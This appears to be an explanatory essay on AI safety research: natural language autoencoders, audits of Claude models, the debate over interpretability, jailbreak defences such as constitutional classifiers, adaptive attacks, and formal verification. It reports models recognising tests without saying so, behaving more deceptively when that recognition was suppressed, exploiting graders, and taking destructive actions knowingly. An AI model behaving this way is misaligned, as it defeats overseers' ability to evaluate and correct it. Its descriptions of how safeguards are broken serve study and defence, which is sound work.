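### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves researchers with a huge number of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces ordinary English instead. It uses three copies of a language model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Another, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and the third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that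 text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have conveyed most of what was in it.

Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. The researchers report 1 − *L*/*V*, where *L* is this average error and *V* is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the text did not improve on that guess, and 1 means a perfect copy. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

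This loss does not reward readable or truthful text, so the two trained copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some copies produced garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They later found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

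The researchers could also test an explanation by editing it. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the explanation to mice, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

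The method helped Anthropic find faulty training data while it was developing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the model began to write in it, as if the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

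#### Signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method often found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested when the model had not mentioned a test. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and in 16% of the runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. They appeared in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

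Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by picking 50 random points in each of the model's responses, generating an explanation for each point and having another model judge whether it mentioned a test. They counted the whole response if even one of the 50 explanations did, which makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently, about 5% of all responses would be counted (1 − 0.999^50). In real coding sessions at Anthropic, the rate was 4%, or two out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned being tested.

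Nobody can check directly whether the model had recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to sound like real requests. It also rose when they steered the model towards test recognition and fell when they steered it away. This is good evidence that the method detects something real, but not that the percentages are accurate. In a blackmail scenario, the method found fewer signs of test recognition than appeared in the model's own words, because the 50 random points often missed the sentence in which the model mentioned a test.

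#### A second attempt at the auditing game

The researchers also used the faulty model from the auditing game again, with an AI agent as the auditor. Using a natural language autoencoder and without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports that agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

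The comparison cast doubt on the earlier success with sparse autoencoders. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, previous work had found that sparse autoencoders helped AI auditors only if the autoencoders' training data included the made-up documents about reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include. The new method did not need them, but it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. And when the researchers trained it on a later layer of the same model, its explanations no longer mentioned reward models.

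The explanations also sometimes contain invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them in other ways. The method requires a lot of computation because it generates around 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each activation. This makes it impractical for passages longer than about 10,000 tokens, let alone for monitoring a model throughout its training.

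### Did the findings change a release?

Anthropic explained its decision to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely in terms of the model's capabilities. It ran automated tests in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, could not rule out the risks that call for its third safety level, and released the model with that level's protections. The interpretability audit appears much later in the system card, in the assessment of the model's behaviour.

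Interpretability played a larger part in the case for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published after the launch, argued that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals. Some of the main evidence came from an alignment assessment that drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and outside testing. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks studying the model. Anthropic thought they would probably have noticed a harmful goal that was active in many situations, but not one that appeared only in situations they hadn't studied.

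The report describes the alignment findings as a whole as "load-bearing" for most of the risks it considers. Interpretability alone may not have been, because the other three sources might have been enough without it. It contributed most clearly by answering the objection that the model had passed the tests because it recognised them. The company had run most of its important evaluations both with and without steering to suppress test recognition. It also cited the model's behaviour in early use as evidence against the objection, so the argument would have been weaker without interpretability but would not have failed.

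*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's admission in the system card that the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. This weakened the evidence that Opus 4.6 had improved on the previous model, which had mentioned tests more often.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The technology website allthings.how reports that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic said it had not fully resolved this before release. The company had also asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a draft of its assessment of Opus 4.7. According to that review, Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure and questions about test recognition remained open.

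In June, Anthropic likewise released Claude Mythos 5 despite reporting that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such awareness is more worrying than simple carelessness. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again based its judgements about weapons and automated research on the model's abilities, its safeguards and outside testing.

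Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview from general release, but it said its safety framework had not required this, so that decision doesn't show a written condition about interpretability being applied either. None of these documents reports that an interpretability finding stopped or delayed a release. The findings changed how Anthropic tested its models and how much it trusted the results, and they helped explain a fault in the case of the mistranslated training data. A company could hold a model back for months because of such a finding without disclosing it, so the public record may understate the influence of this work.

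The findings could also make a reassuring conclusion look firmer than it is. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that the card underestimates the model's recognition that it is being tested. The review also points out that the models judging the results mostly come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

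### The dispute over its theory of impact

Pre-release auditing was one of the 19 routes on Neel Nanda's list, and Anthropic has taken it further than the others. Progress on auditing doesn't automatically carry over to the other routes. Regulators, for example, would need methods that give different inspectors the same answer, and a tool whose explanations contain invented details can't yet do that.

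In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was especially sceptical about using interpretability to detect deception. To show that a model is not deceptive, auditors would have to account for all of its internals, not just find a part that looks honest. Segerie expected behavioural tests to reveal deception with less effort, and warned that a partial understanding could give developers a false sense of control.

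Later evidence supports the first of these points. Anthropic acknowledges that its investigations could miss a goal that is active only in some situations. The argument for relying on behavioural tests has weakened, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Segerie also complained that interpretability mostly explained things after the fact. The mistranslated training data is a modest counterexample, because the researchers used the explanations to predict what they would find.

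Amodei made the opposite case in 2025, starting from the same problem. A deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about its goals, just as people's answers are poor evidence when they are asked whether they are terrorists. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, and these scans would probably become a key part of how they test their most capable models.

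Amodei expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that democratic countries would have a large enough lead to use part of it for interpretability work. He opposed making such scans compulsory while nobody knew what a law should require, but supported requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. Anthropic's own target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Its reports from the first half of 2026 showed that it was still far from this. The company wrote in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that its methods could not yet give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning.

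The disagreement is partly about whether incomplete understanding is useful. Segerie's main worry was that auditors can't prove the absence of deception without understanding nearly everything. Amodei argued that progress is not all-or-nothing, and that each advance improves the chance of catching a problem. Both can be right. A tool that finds a hidden objective in one attempt out of eight is useful if auditors can try many times, but finding nothing with it is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

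Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda had gone on to lead, raised more practical doubts. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that takes very little compute to train. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

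It later proposed what it called a pragmatic approach. Researchers would judge a method by how well it performs on a measurable safety-related task, compared with simpler alternatives, rather than treat fully reverse-engineering a model as the goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the proposal, broadly agrees with it and cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering raised the rate of misbehaviour from a suspicious 0% to a more believable 8%. The review mainly criticises the team for not explaining how researchers would notice if a task stopped being a good stand-in for safety. For instance, a detector could get steadily better at spotting when a model recognises staged blackmail scenarios as tests, while becoming useless for the subtler tests that matter more.

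Anthropic's practice has moved in a similar direction, though the company remains more ambitious. Natural language autoencoders don't recover the steps of a model's computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as itself a black box. Much of the steering in the pre-release audits used directions the auditors obtained by subtracting one set of activations from another. The methods closest to release decisions are therefore mostly different from those the Circuits papers proposed.

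The original approach of reading a network neuron by neuron may still prove useful. If most neurons in the largest models turned out to be readable, researchers could do some of their work without training a separate autoencoder. Neurons are also part of the model's own computation, so studying them avoids the errors an autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs an activation. But layers pass information to one another through a shared channel that isn't made of neurons, and researchers would still need other methods to read it. Even if auditors knew what each neuron does, they would still have the harder task of working out what many thousands of them do together, for example when a model deletes a file it was told to keep.

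## How did adversarial robustness move from image classifiers to AI safeguards?

Adversarial robustness reached AI companies less directly than interpretability did. It began in computer vision, where researchers spent years on a kind of attack that few real attackers had reason to use. Once chatbots arrived, people had obvious motives to attack them. The field's testing habits carried over to chatbots, though much of its mathematics didn't.

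### Tiny changes to images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a different label. The changes they found were almost invisible. In one set of examples, the classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich, whatever it showed.

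When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still got about half of them right. Changes designed to cause errors were less than a tenth as large but made networks fail every time, so the failures were not simply due to the pictures being harder to read. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different structure or different training examples, which suggested that an attacker might not need access to the target system.

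These results contradicted the common assumption that a classifier is reliable at least on inputs very close to its training examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed these failures to the largely linear way networks combine their inputs. A network adds up thousands of weighted pixel values, so thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can together change the total by a large amount.

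The standard definition of robustness requires the label to stay correct under every change δ to the picture whose size is at most ε. Researchers often measured size as the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, a pixel with a brightness of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can take any value from 112 to 128.

### Training against the worst case

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets this requirement. Most robustness researchers instead tried to train networks to meet it, and then attacked them to see whether the training had worked. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

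min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The trainer chooses θ, the numbers inside the network. The attacker sees the network and chooses a change δ to each picture from *S*, the set of allowed changes, which here contains every δ no larger than ε. *L* is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over pictures *x* and their correct labels *y*. The trainer therefore looks for the network with the lowest average loss when the attacker changes each picture to make the loss as large as possible.

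Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on an untouched photograph, but some allowed change raises it to 5. Another has a loss of 0.4 on the same photograph, and no allowed change raises it above 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first network because it minimises loss on the untouched photograph, while adversarial training favours the second because it minimises the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. Networks trained this way perform slightly worse on ordinary photographs.

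If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. Computing this loss exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an automatic search. They restarted the search 100,000 times on some pictures and never found a much better attack. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the approximation was close. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly labelled 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs. An ordinary network labels about 95% of such photographs correctly without an attack.

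### Defences that failed on re-examination

Many other defences had better reported results, but few survived further attacks. A defence can defeat an automatic attack by removing the network's weakness or merely by making it harder for that attack to find, and the test result looks the same either way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding the weakness. They then designed attacks to suit each of the seven, within the limits its developers had set, and defeated six completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks, with 47% accuracy on the colour photographs.

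Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so a standard test couldn't replace a skilled attacker.

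### Would a real attacker do this?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The group included Goodfellow, whose work had helped start the field. They found that well over fifty papers used the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to keep the altered picture indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a convincing one.

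The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down. Similarly, someone who streams a boxing match illegally wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the changes to the video needn't be subtle, because viewers don't mind an obviously cropped picture.

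The distance ε was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet it counts as a large change because so many pixels change value. Gilmer and colleagues therefore proposed sorting attackers by what they can do. Some must preserve the content of an existing picture, some need only avoid arousing suspicion, and some can submit anything.

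The criticism was convincing about security, but security was never the only reason to study small changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an adversary can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, far below what an uninformed person would achieve. On this view, vulnerability to small changes shows something about how machines learn that ordinary accuracy does not measure, even if no criminal ever exploits it.

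### Misuse and gullible overseers

People concerned with large-scale harm had two further reasons to care about robustness. One was misuse. If a model could help someone build a weapon, training it to refuse such requests is useful only if it still refuses determined, inventive users.

The other reason is that AI systems may learn to exploit each other's flaws, even without a human attacker. In a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author argued that future AI systems may pursue goals that other AI systems specify or score. For example, one model might grade another's plans, and training might reward the second model for high grades. Training works like an attacker's search because it reinforces whatever raises the grade. If the grader has a blind spot like those in image classifiers, the second model may learn to exploit it without anyone intending this. The model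 in Anthropic's auditing game learned to exploit errors that its trainers had invented. The same argument applies to AI monitors that watch for destructive behaviour.

This let Hendrycks answer the complaint that the attackers were unrealistic. Automatic search was much stronger against image classifiers than against language models, so attacks on image classifiers were the best available preview of a very capable optimiser. This answer depends on the untested assumption that researchers could learn something from defending image classifiers about defending a grader that reads plans. Hendrycks also conceded that many people already worked on robustness, and gave it the lowest of three ratings for neglectedness.

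### Rare failures and superhuman Go programs

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training against the kind of failure that safety researchers fear, in which a single mistake would be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless substitute task. They had a language model continue short excerpts from fan fiction and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They dropped the restriction to small changes, so an attacker could submit any text.

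Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on those passages. In later rounds, a language model paraphrased the successful passages, and the contractors got a tool that helped them revise their attempts. After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were also milder and more often involved injuries that the text only implied.

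Doubling the time attackers needed to 44 minutes is progress, but someone trying to cause a catastrophe could spend longer than that. On ordinary text, the adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations, and both were so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of harmless ones. This strictness did little harm because the language model could write another continuation, and readers judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones. The same strictness would be a problem for a chatbot, which would soon lose users if it refused a quarter of their harmless questions.

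Highly capable systems can still have rare failures that an adversary can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by provoking blunders. Human experts could learn its strategy well enough to beat several superhuman programs.

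The weakness was hard to repair. When the researchers added a rule that blocked the first strategy they found, further training produced a different one. KataGo remained vulnerable to this second strategy even in versions trained against it. This is more surprising than the failures of image classifiers, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and so had faced an opponent trained to exploit its mistakes from the start.

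The result is discouraging for the use of AI overseers, since it shows that a much weaker system can defeat a stronger one by specialising in its faults. But the attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while it stayed the same. A company could deny attackers that advantage by limiting the number of attempts or replacing the overseer from time to time.

### Chatbots bring real attackers

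After companies released chatbots to the public, researchers no longer had to invent a motive for the attacker. Users tried jailbreaks to get answers the chatbots were meant to refuse, and outsiders could use prompt injection to make an assistant act against its user's interests. These attackers matched the least restricted kind that Gilmer and colleagues described, because they could enter any text.

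The definition of failure also changed. An image classifier fails when its label doesn't match the picture, so an altered picture only counts as an attack if it still shows the same thing. A chatbot that gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon has failed no matter what the user typed. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, so ε, the limit on how much the input can change, no longer applies.

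Anthropic concentrated on what it calls universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a person without expertise would need correct help with many steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, and couldn't tell good instructions from bad. They concluded that an occasional leaked answer would do much less harm than a universal jailbreak.

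### Constitutional classifiers

The defence starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which for instance permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes many requests and answers of each kind, and the researchers vary them through translation, paraphrase and known styles of jailbreak. They use the results to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after every token of the chatbot's answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway.

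Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions, described the system's design and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the system answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got answers that matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions, counting all attempts together.

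Sharma and colleagues use that score of six out of ten to illustrate how much the defence might help. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer for each of ten independent steps in a process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation would not hold for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked for one step would probably work for the others too.

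The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests using kinds of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data. The system blocked more than 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. The classifiers raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the human attackers had not targeted this version, so the evidence that people couldn't break the defence came from a different system than the evidence that it was practical for a company to run.

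*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of that gap. Further testing had shown that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, so the new design assessed each answer together with the request that led to it. This worked better but required 50% more computation. The researchers then added a lightweight first stage that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to this classifier.

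The first stage of the final version's defence against misuse is a linear probe, a simple tool that interpretability researchers use to study models. Linear probes had outperformed sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. The probe reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

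| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The savings in computation are large and easy to trust, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the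 tests, so the results aren't fully comparable.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. This result should be read with caution because paid testers of the two-stage system had also found no attack that made it answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

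Anthropic developed the classifiers to meet commitments in its safety framework, which requires stronger protection for more capable models. The final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released under its third safety level. The classifiers are therefore part of the company's case for releasing the model.

### The attacker moves second

Most published defences for language models have done much worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, as earlier researchers had done to break defences for image classifiers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.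 One defence against prompt injection let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

The developers had mostly tested their defences against lists of old attacks, or against automatic methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice of image researchers a decade earlier. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, and compared the participants' attacks with an automatic search on a subset of the defences. The participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. With images, automatic attacks had easily outperformed people.

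Four of the twelve defences were filters that, like Anthropic's, screen text for signs of an attack. The automatic search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The constitutional classifiers were not among the twelve, so these results do not show that they would fail as badly. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the filter's confidence score as feedback, which a company can keep from its users. They counted each successful attack, whereas Anthropic was looking for methods that worked on nearly every question, so a filter can do well by Anthropic's standard and still let many individual attacks through.

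Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they doubt that researchers can tell whether the field is improving. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge answers, but that model can make mistakes and is itself vulnerable to attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes it difficult for outsiders to repeat a test. Layers of secret safeguards may protect users, but they also prevent the close examination that exposed many weak defences in the past.

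Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that the old problems were easier only because they were artificial, and that researchers have finally started on the real ones. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to break, as Casper and Mindermann also report. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the best ones.

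Making a jailbreak take dozens of hours instead of minutes will stop most people who act alone and without expertise, and Anthropic's defence is mainly aimed at them. The extra time does less to stop an organised group, or anyone who can copy an expert's published method.

### How much of the mathematics survived?

The formula that Mądry and colleagues used still describes the contest, but most of its parts have lost their precise meaning.

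| Part of the problem | Image classifiers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | A given picture, changed by at most ε | Any text |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, in the opinion of a person or a model |
| Best way to find attacks | Automatic search | Often skilled people |
| Strongest possible assurance | A proof covering every change up to ε | Failure to break the system after much effort |

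The set *S* now contains every possible message, and the loss *L* is a matter of judgement. Certified defences prove that no change within ε can succeed, so they do not apply when there is no ε. Theorists still study the original problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, concerns the same almost invisible changes to pictures that Szegedy and colleagues discovered.

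The formula's assumption that the attacker responds to the finished defence has held up better. Testing a defence only against existing attacks does not show whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson for training. In computer vision, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed, and only training that searched for new attacks against the network as it learned gave meaningful protection. Anthropic has followed a slower version of this loop, in which people find weaknesses, researchers redesign the classifiers and people attack them again.

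Researchers also changed how they measure success, from the share of pictures a network gets right to the effort needed to break a system. Ziegler and colleagues counted the minutes a contractor took to find a failure, and Cunningham and colleagues count hours. These figures help compare safeguards, but unlike a proof about ε, they depend on the attacker's skill and motivation.

Rando and colleagues want researchers to recover some of the lost precision. They suggest that each paper state whether it addresses a real threat or a scientific question, and that scientific work focus on narrow, formal problems. For instance, researchers could study jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a fixed number of words. This limit would restore a well-defined set *S* and allow fair comparisons between defences. It would also invite the objection Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018, because no real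 attacker would respect the limit.

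## Why has formal verification stayed at the edge?

While attackers were breaking one defence after another, some researchers expected mathematical proof to end the cycle. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, predicted that guarantees against attackers would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification". *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what tests can miss. A network read a handwritten eight correctly, and a strong automatic attack with ten random restarts couldn't fool it. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read the eight as a two.

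AI companies still test their models' safeguards rather than formally verifying them. One obstacle is scale, because verifiers can only handle networks far smaller than a chatbot. The other is specification, because nobody knows how to define mathematically most of what people want from a chatbot.

### A small proof

For example, a network with two inputs might compute *y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The specification requires *y* to be positive whenever *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing can't cover every allowed pair because there are infinitely many. Interval bound propagation, the simplest kind of verification, instead works out a range for each number in the network.

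1. *a* + *b* lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
2. *a* − *b* lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. *y* is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves that *y* is positive for every allowed pair. But a failed proof is not evidence of a fault in the network. If the specification required *y* to exceed 0.7, the method would fail even though the requirement holds. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so *y* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is at least 0.8. The method gives a lower bound of only 0.6 because it lets *a* be 0.9 in one place and 1.1 in the other.

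Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint μ and its radius *r*. A layer with weights *W* and constants *c* turns these into *W*μ + *c* and |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs, so uncertainties add up instead of cancelling. In the example, the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, while the true radius of 2*b* is 0.2.

Depth makes this worse. Half the sum of the two ReLU outputs is *a* again, and half their difference is *b*. A deeper network could compute these halves and pass them through the same two ReLUs. It would end up with exactly the same *y*, but the extra layers would make the bounds much looser.

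| Passes through the ReLUs | True range of *y* | Interval bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.6 to 2.3 |

After three passes the method can't even prove that *y* is positive. Better verifiers track expressions such as 2*b* as well as ranges, and this works well as long as it is clear which ReLUs will output zero.

### The cost of an exact answer

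If *b* can instead go as high as 1.2, *a* − *b* can be negative, and a verifier has to consider two cases to get an exact answer. If *a* is at least *b*, then *y* = 2*b* as before, which is at least 0.8. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the second ReLU outputs zero and *y* = *a* + *b*, which is more than 1.8. So *y* is never below 0.8. Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so *n* of them give up to 2^*n*.

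There is probably no general way to avoid this growth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve a large family of hard problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. The problems are connected because one can build a network from a logic puzzle so that some input produces a forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution.

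The worst case need not be typical, however. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values that may break the rules, such as a ReLU with an input of −2 and an output of 1, and repairs them step by step. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when these repairs aren't enough, and in practice many ReLUs didn't need to be split.

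Katz and colleagues tried formal verification on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Earlier tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs. The researchers proved, for instance, that a network never reports the way as clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This useful property was easy to write down because the network's inputs already include both aircraft's speeds and courses.

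### DeepMind's verification team

Gowal and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, attacked the problem of scale from the other side. They didn't look for a cleverer verifier. They trained networks that even crude interval bounds could verify, at a cost of only about two ordinary runs of the network for each calculation of the bounds. Training minimised

*L* = κ*L*_fit + (1 − κ)*L*_spec

where *L*_fit is the ordinary loss on an untouched picture. *L*_spec is the loss in the worst case that the bounds allow, with the correct label at its lowest possible score and every other label at its highest. Training began with κ = 1 and no allowed change to the picture, then gradually gave the worst case more weight and allowed larger changes. The networks adapted so that their interval bounds became much tighter.

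On small colour photographs with changes of at most 8/255, the share of pictures without a proof of the correct label fell from 78.22% under the best earlier method to 67.96%. The team also trained the largest network that anyone had meaningfully verified, using downscaled pictures in 1,000 categories. Even with changes of at most 1/255, they could prove the correct label for only about 6% of pictures, compared with the 0.1% that guessing would get right.

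*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) set out a wider programme from the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. It defined a bug as any behaviour that conflicts with a specification, and said researchers should search for bugs, train models to avoid them and prove that none remain. The group hoped to move beyond robustness to small changes in images, to properties such as obeying the laws of physics, but acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to specify precisely.

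A different team at DeepMind worked on what the company called AI safety, so verification was done alongside safety research but not as part of it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, described the safety team's agenda separately, as understanding agents' incentives, avoiding side effects and modelling rewards.

The team still existed in about 2021, when a talk abstract at Los Alamos National Laboratory credited it with proofs about networks that had previously been out of reach. Kohli went on to lead DeepMind's scientific research, and in 2023 he and Gowal launched SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. The team's approach to training has lasted longest in academic research. In 2024 Dvijotham and two of his co-authors on the 2018 paper helped publish a successor method, which researchers still use to train the hardest networks in verification contests.

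### How large a network can researchers verify?

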